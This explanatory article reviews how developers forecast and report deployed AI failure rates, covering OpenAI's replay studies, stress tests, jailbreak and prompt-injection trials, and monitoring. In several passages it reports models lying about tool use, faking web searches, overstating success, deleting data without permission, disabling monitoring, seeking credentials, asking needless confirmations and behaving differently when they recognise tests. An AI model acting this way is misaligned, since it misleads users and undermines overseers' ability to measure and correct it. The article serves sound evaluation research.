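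Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Besides the temporary chats and other traffic mentioned earlier, they excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products, so the results provide little evidence about business use.

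They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. They registered their forecasts and analysis plan on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

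### How they scored the forecasts

Most of the study's results use multiplicative error, which is 2 whether a forecast is twice the observed rate or half of it. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers calculated the rate for K failures in N replies as (K + ½) / (N + 1) instead of K / N.

For the registered tests they used a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p and the developer later finds K failures in N replies, then

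loss = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)]

A lower loss means that the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. If the developer finds 20 failures in 100,000 conversations, the loss is 6.1 higher for a forecast of 0.04% than for one of 0.02%, because 20 failures would be about 460 times as likely at a true rate of 0.02% as at 0.04%.

This score gives more weight to common failures. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low and the one for extremism was 3.5 times too low. The error on fabricated facts still counted about 40 times as much, because fabricated facts were 70 times as common as extremism.

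### Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall

For changes of at least 1.5 times, deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. The full results, which cover nine types of disallowed content across three releases, are less one-sided:

| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
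| 13 with a change of at least 1.5 times | 12 | 7 |
| The same without extremism (10) | 9 | 7 |
| The same 13, GPT-5.4 only (4) | 4 | 2 |
| 14 with a smaller change | 8 | 9 |

Extremism accounts for three of the 13 large changes. None of the models failed on a Challenging Prompt about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. This is a weakness of a stress test on which nothing fails. But the simulation's success on extremism is also based on very few failures. The simulated rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 replies, or about one to four failures in a sample of 200,000.

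Nine of the 13 cases behind the 92% success rate come from the retrospective forecasts, though a forum post about the work of Williams and colleagues presents the rate as a result of the GPT-5.4 study. When the researchers included the failures that Challenging Prompts don't cover, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes.

### Forecasting the rate itself

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. An error of that size would mean forecasting about 133 or 300 failures a month when 200 are later observed. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

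These figures are less impressive than they sound, because failure rates often change little between releases. A developer who had used GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's would also have had a median error of about 1.5, judging by the published rates, and a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation.

The registered test gave the same answer. The simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of unchanged rates for 11 of 20 kinds of failure, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

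| Type of failure | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

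Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. A developer who assumed unchanged rates would have missed the increase. But the simulation was wrong by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast implied a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

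The overall comparison also depends heavily on single categories. The simulation would have had the lower average loss if the comparison had left out the fabricated-facts category, where, as described earlier, someone had copied the previous model's rate incorrectly.

Results changed as the researchers revised their forecasts and corrected errors. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation had the lower loss, followed by a one-sided p-value for the average loss:

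| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The final p-value against Challenging Prompts is just below the usual 0.05 threshold. However, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in their Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it improved those forecasts. They say the result should not count as confirmatory. The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

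Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted rates more accurately than an assumption of no change in 8 of those 11 categories, and in only 3 of the other 9. Changes matter most to a developer, but dividing the results this way favours the simulation, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11. The developer also can't know before the release which categories those will be.

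### Changed traffic and unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because users send different messages to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in production. To separate these, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own and then replayed that too:

observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / rate on replayed new traffic) × (rate on replayed new traffic / forecast from old traffic)

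The first factor compares GPT-5.4 in production with GPT-5.4 in the simulation on similar conversations, so it measures how faithful the replay is. The second compares results from the same model in the same simulation on different conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic.

For example, suppose the developer forecasts 0.010% from old traffic, gets 0.016% when it replays the new traffic, and observes 0.020% in production. Changed traffic accounts for a factor of 1.6 and unfaithful replay for a factor of 1.25, which together make the forecast half the observed rate. If the observed rate had been 0.010%, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have matched the observed rate.

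For GPT-5.4, unfaithful replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so changed traffic can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, and the replay accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the production system. They say they have since fixed this, but the forecasts above don't show how much the fix helps.

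The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the effect would stay small after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the developer in the running example let its assistant send emails for the first time, no old conversation would show how people used that feature.

Failure rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the opposite was true for the quarter of categories with the most variation. This may be a reason to replay only the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from longer periods and later thought recent data might have been better.

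### Looking for failures that nobody has listed

The third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of the 700,000 production conversations found none. In a sample that size, a failure at that rate would occur 20 times on average and would have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

This conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new kind of failure that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for this is one retrospective test, in which the researchers audited a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the model's release. But according to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so rarer behaviours might be harder to find.

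### Converting stress-test scores into base rates

Most developers already have stress-test scores, so a formula that converts them into deployment rates would be useful. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't work, as the first section showed for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1, the Challenging Prompts rate was about 125 times the production rate for sexual content and about 1,300 times for self-harm. Giving each type of failure its own number doesn't work either, because the ratio changes from model to model:

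| Challenging Prompts rate ÷ production rate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Self-harm | 910 | 1,310 | 940 | 350 |
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 51 | 210 | 84 | 180 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |

The ratio varies least for violence. For hate, using GPT-5's ratio to forecast GPT-5.2's production rate would have given an estimate almost nine times too low.

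*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real use. For this to reproduce OpenAI's production rates, hateful requests would have to make up 0.10% of traffic for GPT-5 and 0.85% for GPT-5.2. Users' behaviour may have changed, but a simpler explanation is that Challenging Prompts about hate differ from ordinary requests on the same subject. The formula works only if the model fails equally often on both kinds of request.

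Williams and colleagues used a more flexible formula. For each type of failure, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(production rate) = α · log(Challenging Prompts rate) + β

A slope α of 1 would mean a fixed conversion factor between stress-test and production rates. The rounded published rates give slopes from about −1.0 to 0.8 for the eight types on which at least one earlier model failed. The slopes for sexual content and violent wrongdoing are negative, which implies that a model with a worse stress-test score will do better in production. Each line is fitted to only three earlier models, so the slopes are mostly noise.

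The next table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4, again per 100,000 replies:

| Type of failure | From Challenging Prompts | Previous model's rate | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
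| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 16 times too low. Earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of these Challenging Prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed on none. The smoothing formula turned zero failures into a rate of roughly 0.15%, and forecasting then required extending the line far beyond the data. The forecast also depended on the size of the test set. If GPT-5.4 had passed every prompt in a set twice as large, the forecast would have been about 0.4 instead of 0.7.

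On these nine types of failure, the developer would have had a lower average loss if it had ignored the stress-test scores and reused the previous model's rates. Lines fitted to more models might be better, and the Challenging Prompts forecasts did beat the simulation on harassment, self-harm and violence. OpenAI did not design the Challenging Prompts set to predict deployed rates. It says it introduced the set to keep measuring progress after models neared the maximum score on earlier tests.

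Other evidence suggests caution about benchmarks in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict behaviour in real use. Industry practitioners interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) did not name published benchmarks among the safety evaluations that inform their companies' important decisions.

### When models recognise a test

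So far, the probability of failure f(x) has depended only on the input. If a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it, a stress test can give the wrong failure rate even for the prompts it contains.

Williams and colleagues measured three signs of this in GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to say whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They also had monitors check the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or score it.

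| Source | Copies call it a test | Mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developer doesn't want, and reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. GPT-5.2's copies recognised tests mainly by obvious features of the test format, such as exam-style questions.

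The first column shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't prove that it noticed while answering. The second column may be too low, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The average for scheming is also misleading, because about 6,000 of the 10,000 examples came from one dataset, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. The model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of that dataset's examples, but never did in 8 of the other 14 datasets.

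If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the measured failure rate is too low. Suppose the assistant in the running example recognises half of the red team's 10,000 prompts as tests and behaves perfectly on those. It would still fail on 20% overall, but it might fail on 40% if customers sent the same prompts. Some models also deliberately do worse in tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the error can go in either direction. The developer can't correct for it without knowing how the same model behaves on the same prompts when it doesn't suspect a test.

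OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to the news outlet Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

However, test awareness probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts predict deployed rates so poorly. The prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that models don't tend to recognize its tests built from production traffic as tests. The table doesn't include Challenging Prompts, so there is no direct measurement of test awareness on them. The way OpenAI selected the prompts is enough to make their failure rates unrepresentative.

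Replayed traffic triggered fewer mentions of testing than real traffic did, about 21 compared with 54 in samples of 300,000. A reply to the forum post about Williams and colleagues' research suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that these are less common in simulations. If so, a replay can seem less like a test than real use does because it leaves out some of these surprises.

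### Replaying work with tools

Replay is harder when a model uses tools to edit files or send requests to other systems. A new model could cause real damage if its actions took effect, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses.

They tested this on the employee Codex sessions mentioned earlier. The imitating model could see the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of cases when the imitating model had none of this information and in 49.5% when the imitating model had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

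GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the model imitating the tools, so a different judge might notice differences it missed. Stronger evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions, which gave misalignment rates close to the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

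OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many high-severity warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a comparison with Astra's real sessions could show whether that forecast was accurate.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can replay public conversations from WildChat. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, predicted failure rates for the three newest models were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would have the lower failure rate were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

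In their broader study of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found a correlation of 0.65 between failure rates on WildChat and in production, measured on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation arises because some kinds of failure are always more common than others. To check whether WildChat could distinguish between models, they ranked the models separately for each kind of failure. The average rank correlation with production was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in production, although the old WildChat conversations came from models that didn't have this failure.

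Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which makes some forms of dishonesty harder to grade. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty, in which the model presents a guess as a fact, roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure connected with agentic work (longer tasks in which the model uses tools) as for the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, since six of the eight misaligned behaviours are on the agentic list. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging. Since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few agentic forecasts were probably wrong by a factor of more than 100, and an outside auditor cannot know in advance which ones.

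### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model replied to 10,000 conversations, and they used GPT-5.4 to check whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight.

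Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Something in ordinary conversations may also predict dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common problems such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. If so, the agreement provides little information about rare and serious failures.

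The models' ages might also explain some of the agreement. Newer models scored better on both methods, so the rankings could be similar even if the methods measured different things that had each improved over time. The researchers also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

An OpenAI model might judge other OpenAI models too kindly. Repeating the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. Nobody has compared the WildChat results for other companies' models with production rates, so their agreement with Petri can't show whether they predict how often those models fail in use.

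### What outsiders have been able to check

OpenAI employees ran both studies on OpenAI's models, using OpenAI's graders and private data. They published several results that count against their method, along with the mistakes they corrected. No outside group appears to have replicated either study, and there has been little public criticism. Press coverage has sometimes been less careful than the research. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures for the direction of change but doesn't mention that, overall, the simulation predicted rates no better than assuming they would stay the same.

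Outside researchers can repeat the WildChat replays, but to check the forecasts they would need production rates that only the developer can measure. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to run the same comparison on their own traffic.

An independent check should also use a different grader or human reviewers. OpenAI used the same graders for its forecasts and for the observed rates, so the study tests how well the forecasts predict what the graders will flag. With the imperfect grader from the running example, halving the true failure rate would barely change the measured rate. A forecast of no change would look accurate to within 8%, even though it was off by a factor of two for the failures users encounter.

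## Reporting deployed failure rates

A failure rate of 0.02% is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer counted and how. The table lists what developers should state when they publish a rate, with a forecast from the GPT-5.6 system card as an example. In that forecast, OpenAI estimated that its graders would find a harassment policy violation in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns by GPT-5.6 Sol.

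| What to state | GPT-5.6 Sol, harassment |
|---|---|
| Unit | One turn |
| Population and exclusions | ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, without multimodal conversations |
| Period | Past GPT-5.5 conversations; the text gives no dates |
| Selection method | Uniform random sample, with the last reply regenerated by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Grader and its error | Automated; OpenAI warns of limited precision for rare failures but gives no error rates |
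| Interval | None in the text |
| Safeguards | Off: the rate covers the model's own output |

The missing interval matters because the text doesn't give the sample size either. If OpenAI replayed 100,000 turns, the estimate would come from about nine failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 17 per 100,000. With a million turns, the range would be about 7 to 11.

A developer should also say whether a rate is a forecast or a measurement, and later publish the measured rate next to the forecast. Williams and colleagues argue that publishing both in system cards would make risk assessments more transparent. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but hasn't published measured rates next to them, because it has since changed its simulation so much that it no longer considers a fair comparison feasible.

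Safeguards can greatly reduce the number of failures users see. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the model fails on 19.4% of the Challenging Prompts about sexual content when tested without safeguards. OpenAI adds a separate safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, so the same prompts should cause fewer visible failures in the product. If the developer in the running example added a filter that blocked 150 of the month's 200 failures, customers would see a failure in only 0.005% of conversations, but the model's failure rate would still be 0.02%. The 0.02% figure shows how much the developer depends on the filter.

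### Turns, conversations and users

The same 200 failures give very different percentages depending on the unit. Suppose each customer has 30 conversations a month, so that about 33,000 people have the million conversations between them. If failures are independent, a customer's chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)³⁰ = 0.6%

If the failures are concentrated among a few customers, fewer people are affected. The table also assumes an average of four replies per conversation and one bad reply in each failed conversation.

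| Unit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replies | 0.005% |
| Conversations | 0.02% |
| Customers, if failures are independent | 0.6% |
| Customers, if each affected customer has ten failures | 0.06% |

A developer could make the assistant look 120 times safer by reporting the share of replies that fail instead of the share of customers affected. The share of customers also depends on the reporting period, since a longer period gives each person more chances to encounter a failure. The developer can't calculate this share from the failure rate per conversation alone, so it needs to sample customers and grade all their conversations for the month.

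### When the count is zero

If a developer finds no failures in N conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A failure rate of p has a probability of (1 − p)ᴺ of producing no failures, and setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Suppose the developer finds no instructions for making chemical weapons in its sample of 100,000 conversations. The rate could still be 0.003%, or 30 such failures a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, which is two and a half years of traffic.

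OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and graded any misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. It found no cases at level 4, the level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of level 4 behaviour could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks.

The rule covers only chance error, so if the grader catches half of all failures, the limit doubles. The limit also applies only to the kind of input in the sample. In a test by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 further runs whose prompt explained the harm false labels would cause. The zero implies a rate below about 0.015% for that simulated task with that explanation, but it doesn't set a limit for other research tasks.

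### What OpenAI's system cards report

In its cards for GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeats its warning that error rates on Challenging Prompts do not represent average production traffic.

OpenAI tries to convert one stress-test result in the GPT-5.5 Instant card into a natural rate. It tested whether the model gives stereotyped answers depending on whether a user's name is typically male or female. It used prompts that it considers ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, then divided the result by ten to get 0.0101. But as the first section showed, no single factor converted GPT-5.4's stress-test rates into production rates. OpenAI also selected the bias prompts using an older model, GPT-4o-mini, so the factor of ten may not suit GPT-5.5 Instant.

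OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models, has separate tables for "production prompts" and "synthetic prompts". The production prompts come from real users, but OpenAI picked them because earlier voice models had handled them badly. It wrote the synthetic prompts to target difficult cases. Neither table shows how often the models fail in ordinary use, and OpenAI describes the production results as "not prevalence weighted".

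Keeping the tables separate is still useful. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the AI, the rate of safe replies to production prompts fell from 88% for the previous model to 82% for GPT-Live-1. On synthetic prompts, the rate rose from 72% to 91%. A simple average of the two rates would rise from 80% to 86.5% and hide the possible decline on real conversations. That decline was not statistically significant, but a developer would want to investigate it.

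The GPT-5.6 card has both Challenging Prompts scores and forecast natural rates. Two of the forecast rates differed significantly from GPT-5.5's: sexual content violations rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental health replies fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 10% and did not correct for testing several categories, so up to one comparison in ten would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

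OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates to that model family, reports a stress-test result that conflicts with deployment data. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments. The simulations may have exposed a weakness that real users rarely encounter. The online experiments may also have been too small to detect the change. OpenAI doesn't give their size or the observed rates in its account of the conflict, but it plans to investigate the difference.

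### How common a topic is and how often the model fails

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. These estimates describe what users write, though readers can easily mistake them for failure rates. The table combines them with the other results from the same publication.

| Topic | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated reduction in undesired replies in use | Stress-test failures before and after |
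|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 73%, then 8% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 23%, then 9% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 50%, then 3% |

The rates in the first two columns again depend on whether users or messages are counted. If signs of psychosis or mania were spread independently across messages, users would have to send about seven messages a week on average to produce both figures. If they send more than that, the signs must be concentrated among fewer people. For suicide, the definitions also differ, because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

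With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are hard to detect and that catching enough of them means accepting some false positives.

Readers can't calculate from the reductions alone how many people received a bad reply. If 10% of the 560,000 people received one before the update, a 65% reduction would lower the number from 56,000 to 19,600 a week. If only 1% did, it would fall from 5,600 to 1,960. To tell these cases apart, readers would need OpenAI to publish the failure rate from before or after the update.

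Stress-test failures fell by about 89% for psychosis or mania and 94% for emotional reliance, more than the estimated reductions in deployment. One possible reason is that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), which tends to favour the new model. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were similar, at 61% in the stress test and 65% in deployment.

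### How video and social media platforms report rates

Since 2021, YouTube has published a natural rate called the Violative View Rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions into a quarterly estimate. The rate excludes spam. Meta also measures prevalence by views, and both companies can use the weighted sampling described earlier.

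Before introducing the rate, YouTube reported how many videos it had removed. That number can rise because people upload more bad videos or because YouTube gets better at finding them, so it doesn't measure what viewers encounter. The rate does, because it is the share of views that go to bad videos. Each bad video counts once per view, so one that YouTube removes before anyone watches it adds nothing. For a chat assistant, the closest equivalent is the share of replies that are failures *and* reach the user.

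Google also paid for an outside review of the method. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) reports that the reviewer, Arnold Barnett, read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and analysed summary data. He called the method "thoroughly sensible". The review is useful evidence about the sampling and statistics, but checking the rate itself would also require someone outside the company to label a sample of views.

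### Severe harms and determined attackers

Average failure rates are a reasonable focus for some kinds of failure, though a common objection is that they hide the failures that matter most. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's greater attention to production traffic and isn't very concerned that people can jailbreak a model into hateful statements if such output is rare in practice.

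This reasoning doesn't work for failures that could kill many people. Suppose the assistant in the running example went from giving instructions for chemical weapons in one in ten million conversations to one in 100,000. It would then give them ten times a month instead of about once every ten months. Total failures would rise from about 200 to 210, and the developer could not distinguish that increase from chance in its sample.

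Attackers also adapt after a release. If someone posts a jailbreak that works 40% of the time, and customers try it in 5,000 extra conversations the next month, they will cause 2,000 more failures and raise the base rate from 0.02% to about 0.22%, even though the model hasn't changed. The previous month's estimate, though correct for that month, would be far too low for the next.

OpenAI accepts part of this objection and considers traditional evaluations better than deployment simulation for rare but severe risks.

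The developer can report natural frequency, stress-test success and severity separately. The stress-test results should include persistent attackers. In one set of jailbreak tests for Astra, attackers could adjust their approach over several turns, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt against Astra would be only about 0.6%. Reporting only that rate would make Astra look safer than it is against someone who keeps trying.

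Reporting each severity level separately also shows changes that a total would hide. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, graders flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at severity 1 or 2, mostly for problems such as overstating success. They flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, at severity 3, which includes deleting cloud data without permission and disabling monitoring systems. If severity-3 flags had doubled, the share of tasks with any flag would have risen only from about 13.68% to 13.75%. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's total was lower.

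If a developer combined the figures by giving severe failures more weight, the score would depend more on the chosen weight than on the assistant's behavior. In the running example, the monthly score would be about 300 if one set of chemical-weapon instructions counted as much as 1,000 ordinary failures, and about 100,200 if it counted as much as a million. Weights may help a developer set priorities, but readers need the separate figures to apply their own.

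Even with separate figures for stress tests and deployment, a developer can't predict what attackers will discover next, so it has to repeat its stress tests with new attacks and date each result. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and it said it would keep searching during deployment.

### When attack success rates can be compared

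*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. Researchers therefore need to define what counts as success, which harmful requests they want to cover and what the attacker is allowed to do.

The paper's main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreaking methods. They reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an existing one called GCG. Their method generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. For GCG, they generated a single answer after optimising the attack. The gap therefore reflects the number of answers as well as the quality of the attacks.

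When part of the experiment was repeated on two Llama 2 models, the success rate with one answer per request stayed at about 20% under most settings. When a request counted as successful if any of 49 answers worked, the rate rose with settings that made the answers more varied. In another test, a Llama 2 model received ordinary harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on that model. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the graders differed, but simple repetition is a strong baseline.

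The running example has the same issue. The red team tried each of its 10,000 prompts once, and 20% succeeded. If the same 2,000 prompts always work and the others never do, trying each prompt ten times would still give 20% that succeed at least once. If every prompt has an independent 20% chance on each attempt, 89% would succeed at least once in ten attempts.

Even when the number of attempts is the same, the requests may not measure what researchers intend. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% for prompts about political activities on two OpenAI models. In the paper's assessment, answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

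The paper also recommends reporting a grader's performance separately for each system and attack method, because its error rates can differ between systems.

Failure rates also depend on the instructions and the test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack outside software projects during simulated hacking exercises. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. Reporting either rate, 12% or 0.4%, without the instructions would be misleading.

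These conditions don't apply to red-teamers who only want to find failures, since they don't need a comparable success rate.

### A model report for the running example

The developer can now publish its two figures side by side. The report below assumes that the grader is accurate, as in the first section, and that 500 of the red team's prompts asked for instructions to make chemical weapons, none successfully. The developer can't know that the grader is accurate, so the report includes the results of a human check.

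| | Natural traffic | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 20 failures in 100,000 conversations (0.02%) | 2,000 failures in 10,000 prompts (20%) |
| 95% interval | 0.012% to 0.031% | 19.2% to 20.8% for similar prompts |
| Unit | One conversation | One prompt, tried once |
| Population | All customer conversations, including attacks; excludes the developer's own accounts | Prompts the red team wrote to cause failures |
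| Period | One calendar month | The same month and model version |
| Selection | Uniform random sample of 10% | Chosen by testers, with no known selection probability |
| Grader | Automated; reviewers confirmed all 20 failures and found no others in a random 15,000 of the remaining conversations, so missed failures could add up to 0.02 percentage points | Automated; reviewers checked every label |
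| Safeguards | On | On |
| Most severe failure: chemical-weapon instructions | None found; a rate of up to 0.003% is plausible | None in 500 relevant prompts; a rate of up to 0.6% is plausible for similar prompts |
| What the result does not show | This rate does not show how well the assistant would resist new or more persistent attacks. | This rate does not show how often customers encounter failures. |
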